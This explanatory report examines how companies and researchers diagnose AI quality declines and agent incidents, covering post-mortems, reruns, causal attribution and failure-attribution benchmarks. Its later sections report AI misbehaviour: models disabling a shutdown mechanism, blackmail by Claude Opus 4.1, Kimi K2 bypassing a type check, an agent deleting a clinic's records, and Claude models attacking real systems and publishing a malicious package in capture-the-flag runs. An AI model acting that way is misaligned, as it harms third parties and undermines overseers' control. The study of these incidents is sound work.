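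Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, which ordinary tests did not include, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. One useful clue was that some users complained of reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Lower effort would not explain this, since a model that reasons less uses fewer tokens. Anthropic believes the bug caused it, because each deletion forced its servers to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused.

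Before Anthropic published these findings on April 23, outsiders had attributed the change in behaviour to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from users. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed her Claude Code logs, which covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls according to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*. The agent had begun to do less research before editing files, and the decline matched the week in which Anthropic gradually hid the reasoning. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and did not affect how the model reasoned.

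If he is right, the logs recorded a real decline, but the correlation pointed to the wrong change. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that one warning sign in the logs rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, which also fits the cut in reasoning effort on March 4. Users could change that setting, so Laurenzo could have tested this explanation by setting the effort back to high and repeating some of her tasks.

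The dates of complaints are a poor guide to when their causes occurred. When *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on April 14, Anthropic had already reversed two of the changes and had not yet made the third. Some users may still have had the bug because they had not updated the program, and others may have been describing their experience of the previous month.

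### Faults in the serving system

Serving faults often affect only some requests, so users report conflicting experiences. Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem describes three such faults that overlapped. From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change began to increase the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The misconfiguration behind the Thai and Chinese characters began on August 25, and a fault in token selection appeared at about the same time.

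Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Willison (2025) followed the company's status notices. They at first mentioned only bugs in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, and later added longer-lasting bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic published a full explanation on September 17.

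The token-selection fault had two causes, both of them necessary. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem in which the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The workaround also hid a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the root of the original problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. The symptoms then came and went depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually ruled out the weights as the source by writing a short program that reproduced the error on the specialised chip but gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

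The evidence for the bug was weaker for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5. It rolled the code back for Opus 3 because users' reports were compatible with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 and rolled the code back there only as a precaution. Any later improvement in Sonnet 4 would not establish whether the bug had affected it, because Anthropic also repaired the routing and the corrupted characters in the same month.

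Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025, but OpenAI's investigation found no single large cause. The Codex team checked whether the share of users who kept using Codex from hour to hour varied with their model, client version, operating system or subscription, or with the hardware that served them. A lower share on one type of hardware could reflect differences between users, so the team also ran identical tests on each type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse, and the team retired it. A fixed set of tests, run on two months of prompt changes, showed no decline.

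To narrow down the possible causes, the team also switched OpenAI's employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. It blamed a mixture of small problems. The language-switching bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were using compaction, and tests confirmed that the agent did worse each time a conversation was shortened. Users had also connected more tools, so part of the change may have come from their own configurations.

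### When the cause lies in training

Rolling back a model can show that an update caused a problem without showing which part of the update caused it. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a quick remedy for a problem that came from training, so fixing a behaviour by changing the prompt is not evidence that the prompt caused it.

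OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a post that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the longer one of May 2 to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the longer post, OpenAI suggests that changes to how training used feedback, memory and fresher data had weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. To confirm this, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each lacked one change, and it reports no such experiment in the post.

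OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A staggered release can reveal only the problems that someone measures, and the measures here included approval and usage, which flattery may well increase. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not require a test for flattery before release.

A comparison of users can point to the prompt when the cause is in the weights, as happened when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A later analysis found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Their rate of mentions per response was about 78 times everyone else's. The personality's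 prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt seemed the obvious cause.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher. As training continued, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the prompt that first encouraged it. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, which the prompt alone could explain. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

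The explanation came more than five months after OpenAI first measured the habit. By then, outsiders had found an instruction in Codex to avoid goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI has published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can check how GPT-5.5 behaves in Codex without it, but only OpenAI can check the rewards.

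### Grok's prompt

xAI blamed Grok's prompt for at least three public failures in 2025, in February, May and July. On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI found that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning without authorisation, and restored the old version. It announced this two days after the change but, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes, did not disclose who was responsible. It also began to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could follow later changes.

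The published prompts did not establish why Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler on July 8. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line that xAI had added over the July 4 weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that one line could have this effect and thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users.

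xAI gave its own explanation late on July 11. An update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had inserted outdated instructions, and it stayed active for 16 hours. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates, xAI used ablations to identify three harmful lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. One of the others resembles the line that Czopek had found but has different wording. The instructions entered through a separate piece of code, so someone reading the published prompt might never have seen them.

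xAI also stated, in a post that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Thezvi's observation that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally supports this, provided both versions used the same weights. But on July 12 Musk wrote, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt and that too much "garbage" came from the foundation model. The statements are compatible if the outdated lines triggered the behaviour and another model would have resisted them. Giving the same three lines to several models would test that.

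xAI's explanation covers only those 16 hours. Thezvi also describes strongly partisan answers after an upgrade over the July 4 weekend, before the faulty update. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) had reported a similar gap in May. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

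### What outsiders can check

All these post-mortems come from companies investigating themselves. A company chooses which incidents to explain, and it has reasons to blame an accidental bug rather than a decision that saved it money. Its statements can also be accurate but misleading. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. The weights were the same after March 4, but people who kept Claude Code's default settings received weaker answers because of a choice Anthropic had made and announced in the program.

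The accounts are still useful evidence, especially where they include embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's admission that it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Notices written at the time also make it harder to change the story later. Anthropic's status page for the serving faults, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 on September 12, the date the post-mortem gives for that model's rollback.

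Outsiders can sometimes find a cause that the company missed. Codex's client, the part that runs on the user's computer, is open for anyone to inspect. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a programmer using the name johnzfitch, describes a security feature in the client that removed settings telling other programs where to find their software libraries. On some computers, calculations that Codex started then fell back to much slower methods, and in one test a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI's October investigation had tested every client version since 0.40, including 0.43, the first faulty one, but missed the fault, which appeared only on computers with certain library setups. OpenAI merged a fix the day after johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, and thanked the programmer in its release notes. Version 0.43 came out on October 1, so the fault cannot explain the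 complaints from mid-September.

Independent trackers provide a record that the developer does not control. One of them, Marginlab, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the smallest change it can detect is about 13.8 percentage points with one day's results, 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks, and 2.3 points with 1,400 tasks. The prompt line of April 16 was active for four days, or about 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of roughly 7 points or more. If the line lowered Marginlab's scores by 3 points, as it did on Anthropic's test, the tracker would probably have missed it. It would also miss the bug in idle sessions unless it left some sessions idle for an hour.

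A tracker that measures only the finished product can detect a decline but not its cause. Its operator could run the same tasks each day through the latest Claude Code, an old copy of it, and a simple scaffold that calls a pinned model version directly. If only the latest copy did worse, the client or its prompt would be the likely source. If all three did worse, the source would likely be on Anthropic's side. The operator could then send the same requests to another company that hosts the same model. In August 2025, the corrupted characters affected Anthropic's service but not other companies' platforms, so this comparison would have suggested that Anthropic's servers were at fault.

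## Can rerunning the agent show what caused one action?

A daily test can show that an agent has become worse, but not why the support agent emptied one clinic's account on one Saturday. To find out, the software company can try rerunning the agent from the same point. Engineers call several procedures "replay", but only one of them tests causes.

Playing back a record means stepping through the saved transcript, perhaps sending the saved commands to a copy of the database. The model does not run, so playback shows only what happened, not what else could have happened. Rerunning unchanged means restoring the agent's situation and letting the model choose again. If the agent deletes the records in 60 of 100 reruns, deletion was its usual response to that situation. If it deletes them in none of the 100, deletion was either rare (probably below 3%) or depended on something the company failed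 to restore. In an altered rerun, the company changes one component, such as an instruction, and checks whether deletion becomes more or less common.

Instead of rerunning the agent, researchers often have a person or a model read the finished transcript and name the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred in the same run. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

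### How to carry out an altered rerun

Suppose the agent sent the deletion command at step 14, and the company suspects the standing instruction to keep accounts free of stale data. The test would go as follows:

1. Restore the account, the agent's memory and the conversation to their state just before step 14.
2. Remove the instruction and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agent continue many times, and do the same with the instruction still in place.
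4. Compare how often the agent deletes the records in the two groups.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar procedure on agents in a simulated online shop. They restore a state by rerunning the recorded actions from the start, and check that every result matches the record byte for byte. They then replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They also run five continuations from the agent's original action. They call this second group a placebo, because an agent that gets a second try sometimes succeeds without any help.

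The company needs its second group for the same reason. It already has one run with the instruction, Saturday's, but it is investigating that run only because the agent deleted the records. If it compared that run with 100 fresh runs without the instruction, almost any instruction would appear to have caused the deletion.

Where the rerun starts affects what the test measures. Suppose the agent wrote at step 5 that the account had a lot of stale data to clear. If the company removes the instruction just before step 14, that sentence stays in the conversation and may lead to the deletion by itself. Restarting from step 1 would capture the instruction's whole influence, but the agent would make 13 more choices that can vary for other reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which tests changes to what an agent keeps in its context, avoids full reruns partly because of this variation.

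It is also hard to change only one thing. Removing an instruction shortens the prompt, so one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's controls is a harmless text of the same length. A text's apparent source can also affect how a model responds. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which they cite, reports that models corrected wrong claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or memory.

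### Why the same input can give different outputs

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably eliminate chance, so the company may still need many reruns. At that setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. The test mentioned earlier, in which 1,000 runs gave 80 different outputs, comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The prompt, given to a large Qwen model, was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common full answer appeared only 78 times.

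Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Rounding can make the output vary only when the order of these calculations changes, because a chip that repeats them in the same order gets the same result. The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token.

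Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the server slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models, have since added optional modes based on the same principle. Solberg's whole-number models, described earlier, avoid the rounding problem.

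An operator that runs its own model can often get exact repeats. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider for exact repeats, and Shah notes that some current models do not even accept a temperature setting.

Even exact repetition would not identify the cause. Suppose the company reruns a fully deterministic agent without the instruction, and the agent no longer deletes the records. Adding a blank line to the prompt might also have prevented the deletion, by changing which of two almost equally likely tokens the agent chose. To learn whether the instruction matters, the company still has to vary the seed and count how often the agent deletes the records with and without the instruction.

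### What an investigator cannot restore

A restored copy of an agent's environment may lack something that affects later events, even if it matches the saved data exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, restored them, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. The hashes of the restored and saved data matched, but the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. When they saved that position too, the differences disappeared.

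Comparing several restored copies with each other would not have revealed this fault, because the five copies of each state all started from the same wrong position and always matched. A company should therefore compare an unaltered rerun with the original run, at least for the parts that don't depend on the model's choices.

Nobody can take a snapshot of the outside world. A web page that the agent read on Saturday may have changed by Wednesday. The company can give the agent a saved copy, but an altered agent may request a different page that nobody saved. Tools that send emails or take payments would do so again in a rerun, so the company has to replace them with imitations, as Shah does in his demonstrations. The company also needs a backup from before Saturday, because without one the agent would restart in an empty account with nothing to delete.

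Other agents also respond to what an agent does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages as they worked. To rerun one of them, an investigator would have to rerun the others too, or play back their old messages to an agent that may now be asking different questions. The container resets that Wijk and colleagues describe restored only part of the situation. A reset agent continued with its earlier memory while its later messages were still on the shared board, a combination that had never existed before.

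Sometimes investigators cannot rerun the agent because the model is unavailable. METR's investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. An obvious test would be to give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated, but nobody could run it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but its behaviour would mainly be evidence about Sol, not the research model.

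Restricting a model that had attacked another company was a reasonable precaution. The word "encrypted" suggests that OpenAI kept the weights, and if so, someone could run the test later. An ordinary customer may permanently lose the chance to run it when a provider retires a model version.

### Two deletions in a hundred reruns

Suppose the software company gets past these obstacles, restores the account from a backup, and reruns the whole session 100 times with the suspect instruction and 100 times without it. The agent deletes the records in two of the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. This result doesn't settle whether the instruction caused the original deletion, although it seems to suggest that it did.

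If the instruction made no difference, the two deletions could have fallen anywhere among the 200 reruns. The chance that both would fall in the group with the instruction is

100/200 × 99/199 ≈ 0.25.

The chance that both would fall in the other group is the same, so a split this uneven would happen by luck about half the time (two-sided exact p-value of about 0.50).

The result does not rule out the instruction as a cause either. Two deletions in 100 reruns are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, and none in 100 with a rate of up to 3.6%, so the instruction might make deletion many times more likely or have no effect.

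If the agent deleted the records only in reruns with the instruction, the company would need at least six deletions to bring the p-value below 5%. If the agent deleted them in 2% of those reruns, the company would have an 80% chance of seeing at least six deletions in about 400 reruns. It would need another 400 reruns without the instruction for comparison. If the instruction only doubled the deletion rate from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 reruns in each group.

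Starting the reruns later can reduce the number needed. If the agent deletes the records in 40% of reruns that start just before step 14, and in 20% when the company removes the instruction at that point, about 80 reruns in each group would be enough. But the company would then be testing only the influence the instruction still had at step 14.

The two deletions do show that the agent can delete the records when it receives the recorded prompt, so the company can explain the loss without an intruder.

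### When a harm needs two changes

Reruns can also reveal causes that work only in combination, which was one of the four explanations considered earlier for the support agent's decline. Suppose the company tests all four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt, with enough reruns to measure each rate well. Harm occurs in 1% of runs with neither change, 1% with either change alone, and 12% with both.

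One of those 12 percentage points would have been there without either change. The other 11 appear only when both the model and the prompt are new, so undoing either change would remove all 11.

It is tempting to ask how many of the 11 points are due to the model and how many to the prompt. If the company goes by what happens when it undoes a change, each is responsible for all 11, which adds up to 22. If it goes by what happens when it introduces a change alone, each is responsible for none. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages over the orders in which the changes could arrive:

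- If the model changes first, it adds 0 points and the prompt then adds 11.
- If the prompt changes first, it adds 0 points and the model then adds 11.

The average is 5.5 points for each. Shah uses the same method to divide responsibility among the steps of a run. In a simulated failure that required two bad steps, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a total that should have been 0.91.

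The equal split follows from a convention that changes with interchangeable effects receive equal shares, and no experiment could show that the true split was 7 and 4 instead. It also depends on how the company counts the changes. If the company counted two edits in the new prompt separately, and the excess required both edits and the new model, each of the three would get about 3.7 points. The prompt's share would rise from half to two-thirds, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

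### When either cause would have been enough

If the stale memory note and the loose prompt were both present on Saturday, and each was enough to make the agent delete the clinic's records, removing only one would not have prevented the deletion. Testing what would have prevented it would therefore identify neither as a cause, even though something caused it.

Philosophers and computer scientists study such cases as problems of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2005. Roughly, a factor is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome under some permitted setting of the other factors, even if that setting differs from the real one. If the prompt had been careful, removing the note would have prevented the deletion, so the note counts as a cause. The prompt counts as a cause by the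 same reasoning.

In 2015, Halpern revised the definition so that an investigator may hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this version, neither the note nor the prompt is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. The choice of definition may affect whom people blame, but under either one the company has to rerun the agent without the note, without the prompt, and without both. If it only removed one at a time, it might wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the action.

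A Shapley split can't replace the full set of rates. The table compares the earlier example with one in which either change alone raises the rate of harm to 12%.

| Pattern | Neither change | New model only | New prompt only | Both changes | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% | 5.5 and 5.5 |
| Either is enough | 1% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 5.5 and 5.5 |

The split is the same in both rows, but undoing one change solves the problem in the first row and achieves nothing in the second.

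### Repeating a run with the same luck

So far the reruns have measured rates. The clinic may have a narrower question about whether the agent would have deleted its records that Saturday without the instruction.

Suppose the company does enough reruns to establish that the agent deletes the records in 2% of sessions with the instruction and 1% without it. In 10,000 sessions, that is 200 deletions with the instruction and 100 without. If the 100 sessions that end in deletion without the instruction also end in deletion with it, then half of the 200 deletions depended on the instruction. If none of those 100 sessions end in deletion with the instruction, then all 200 depended on it. The rates are consistent with both cases, so the probability that the instruction made the difference on Saturday could be anything from 50% to 100%.

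Counterfactual generation tries to narrow this range by changing the prompt but reusing the random numbers the software used to pick tokens. A company can reproduce those numbers if it saved the seed. If the agent no longer deletes the records, the instruction made the difference, given those numbers.

This conclusion depends on how the software turns numbers into choices. Suppose the agent can only merge or delete, and the software chooses by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. With the instruction, the agent deletes if the number is above 0.98. Without it, one possible program deletes above 0.99. Numbers above 0.99 lead to deletion either way, so half of the deletions made with the instruction depended on it. Another program might delete below 0.01 when the instruction is absent. The deletion rates are still 2% with the instruction and 1% without it, but no number leads to deletion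 in both cases, so every deletion made with the instruction depended on it.

Both programs produce the same rates, so the reruns can't show which one gives the right answer about Saturday. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which uses a related method, acknowledges that its assumption of independent noise selects one causal representation of the agent. An investigator can use the program that was actually running, but the answer then depends partly on an engineering decision that had nothing to do with deleting records.

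This is worse in long texts, because once the altered run produces one different token, the remaining random numbers apply to different sentences. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) also finds that agreement between paired runs collapses if the software sorts tokens by probability before choosing one. A change to the prompt can alter the order, so that the same random number selects a different token.

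Fixed noise can still help locate the step that mattered. Shah's method redraws one step and lets the agent make every later decision afresh. An irrelevant early step can then seem important, because redrawing it also gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. To correct for this, Shah attributes the outcome to the latest step where redrawing still clearly changes it.

Mahale tested both approaches on a simulated run with four steps. One step retrieved information, another was a tool call that usually followed it, and the other two were idle, meaning they had no effect on the outcome. With fresh noise, an idle step before the retrieval appeared exactly as influential as the retrieval. With the original noise, the idle steps correctly showed no effect. But a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the retrieval also showed no effect,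 because its direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancelled out.

The tool call was the cause in all 60 trials under Shah's rule, but the retrieval was the cause in 52 of them under Mahale's measure. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The tool call made the outcome inevitable, and the retrieval determined what the outcome would be. Investigators should state which of these they mean by "the cause".

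### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

An investigator could alter any step of a hundred-step run, so a tool that narrowed down the candidates would save a lot of money. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can find the responsible step by reading the transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. A model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

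Three experts produced the labels by judging what a correction would have done. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on the work and was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Missing information explains part of this poor performance. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of Who&When's cases cannot be attributed reliably from such logs. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs and system details. On average, the best method for reading this fuller record named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system details, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%.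 Letting the method rerun the system from suspect steps raised the full-record results slightly, to 66.7% and 33.3%.

The two benchmarks can also label different steps as the cause of the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. By Who&When's definition, the invention is the decisive step, since it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant labels the failed check instead, because the run could still recover until then. Some failures have no wrong step, because the agent never did something it needed to do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels these at the point where the agent gave up.

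A successor called Who&When Pro avoids arguments over labels by using deliberately created failures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its developers replay a run up to a chosen step and insert one error, so they know where the run went wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs, drawn from 26 other benchmarks. However, an inserted error may not resemble the mistakes agents make by themselves.

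High scores on such benchmarks can be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. On failures where a rerun could confirm the decisive step, this method did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that models trained on one benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. The models had learned to look for the place where an agent's reasoning stopped, and adding relevant reasoning after that place lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

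Canale and Soulis use reruns instead of labels. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The model's score is the agent's success rate after that action minus the placebo's success rate. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so choosing the last step is a poor strategy on this benchmark.

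A successful repair shows where a correction could have made the run succeed, which may not be where the agent went wrong. The right action at step 40 might lead to success even if the agent made its mistake at step 12. The same caution applies to *CausalFlow* (2026), a method that flags suspect steps and proposes corrections. Depending on the benchmark, 68% to 84% of the steps it flagged had a correction that led to success in a rerun. Those steps are useful places to intervene, but correcting other steps might have worked as well.

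The 62 failures are also unusually repeatable. Canale and Soulis began with 124 failures, kept those where the agent failed the same task at least twice in three attempts, then dropped any where the agent often succeeded after a restart. This selection makes the scores more reliable, but it excludes rare accidents, such as a deletion that recurs in 2 of 100 reruns.

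## Did the model's dispositions or its situation produce the action?

The software company might learn from reruns that its support agent deletes records when a certain instruction is present, but not whether to expect trouble from the same model in its billing agent, which has other instructions. That depends on the model's dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. Even with the exact model version and a full transcript, the company could explain the deletion in at least five ways.

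| Explanation | In the clinic's case | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt told the agent to clear stale data | Rewording the prompt |
| False belief | A memory note said the clinic had closed its account | Correcting the note |
| Broken task | The merge tool always failed, so only deletion could remove the duplicates | Repairing the tool |
| Pressure from other agents | A billing agent kept asking for storage space | Blocking its messages |
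| General tendency | The model takes drastic steps whenever it gets stuck | Changing the model, or limiting what it can do |

A model's dispositions and its situation can both contribute to an action. A model that tends to force its way past obstacles does so only when it meets one, and a different model might have responded to the broken tool by asking the clinic what to do. If most other models also delete the records in this situation, the situation explains much of the action. The model's dispositions also explain much of it if the model takes drastic steps in many other situations.

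### Misalignment or mistake?

The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why the answer matters, using the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter. The post calls a bad action a mistake if the AI caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the AI knowingly acted against the user's intent. It defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts.

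The post lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Hopman and colleagues removed a line telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the model's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. The line explains most of the blackmail, but not the remaining 18%. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

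A case study of the model Kimi K2 Thinking shows how to test a motive. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change, but the library already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It might have been avoiding work, or it might have misunderstood the task. The model used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the same situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

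The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi did not pick the narrow review, which would miss the workaround, more often after cheating, though a model that knew it had done wrong might have done so. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that Kimi might have recognised the choice as a test.

### Anthropic's first explanation

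Anthropic explained the same incidents differently in July and September 2026. In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access because of a misconfiguration.

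In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it mistakenly believed they were part of an exercise, a belief Anthropic considered arguably reasonable. Cybersecurity exercises often contain realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

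The reasoning text seemed to support this. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real and dismissed it. An internal research model, the newest of the three, eventually concluded that its target was real, and stopped. Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

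The warning was necessary because each model had faced a different scenario. Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with the real company, which gave the model a reason to think the company was part of the exercise. The research model found that the system it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, a much clearer sign of a mistake. Anthropic had observed only three of the nine possible combinations of model and scenario, and Opus 4.7 might have stopped if it had faced the research model's scenario.

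### Why Anthropic changed its assessment

On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this incident only briefly and doesn't consider it more severe than the others.

The company also withdrew part of its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identifies both biased reasoning and recklessness in the incidents, and classes them as forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercises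 or of attempts to hide what the models had done.

Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

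These figures exaggerate the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the separate copies a direct question, while nobody asked the model during the incident. The copies also had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

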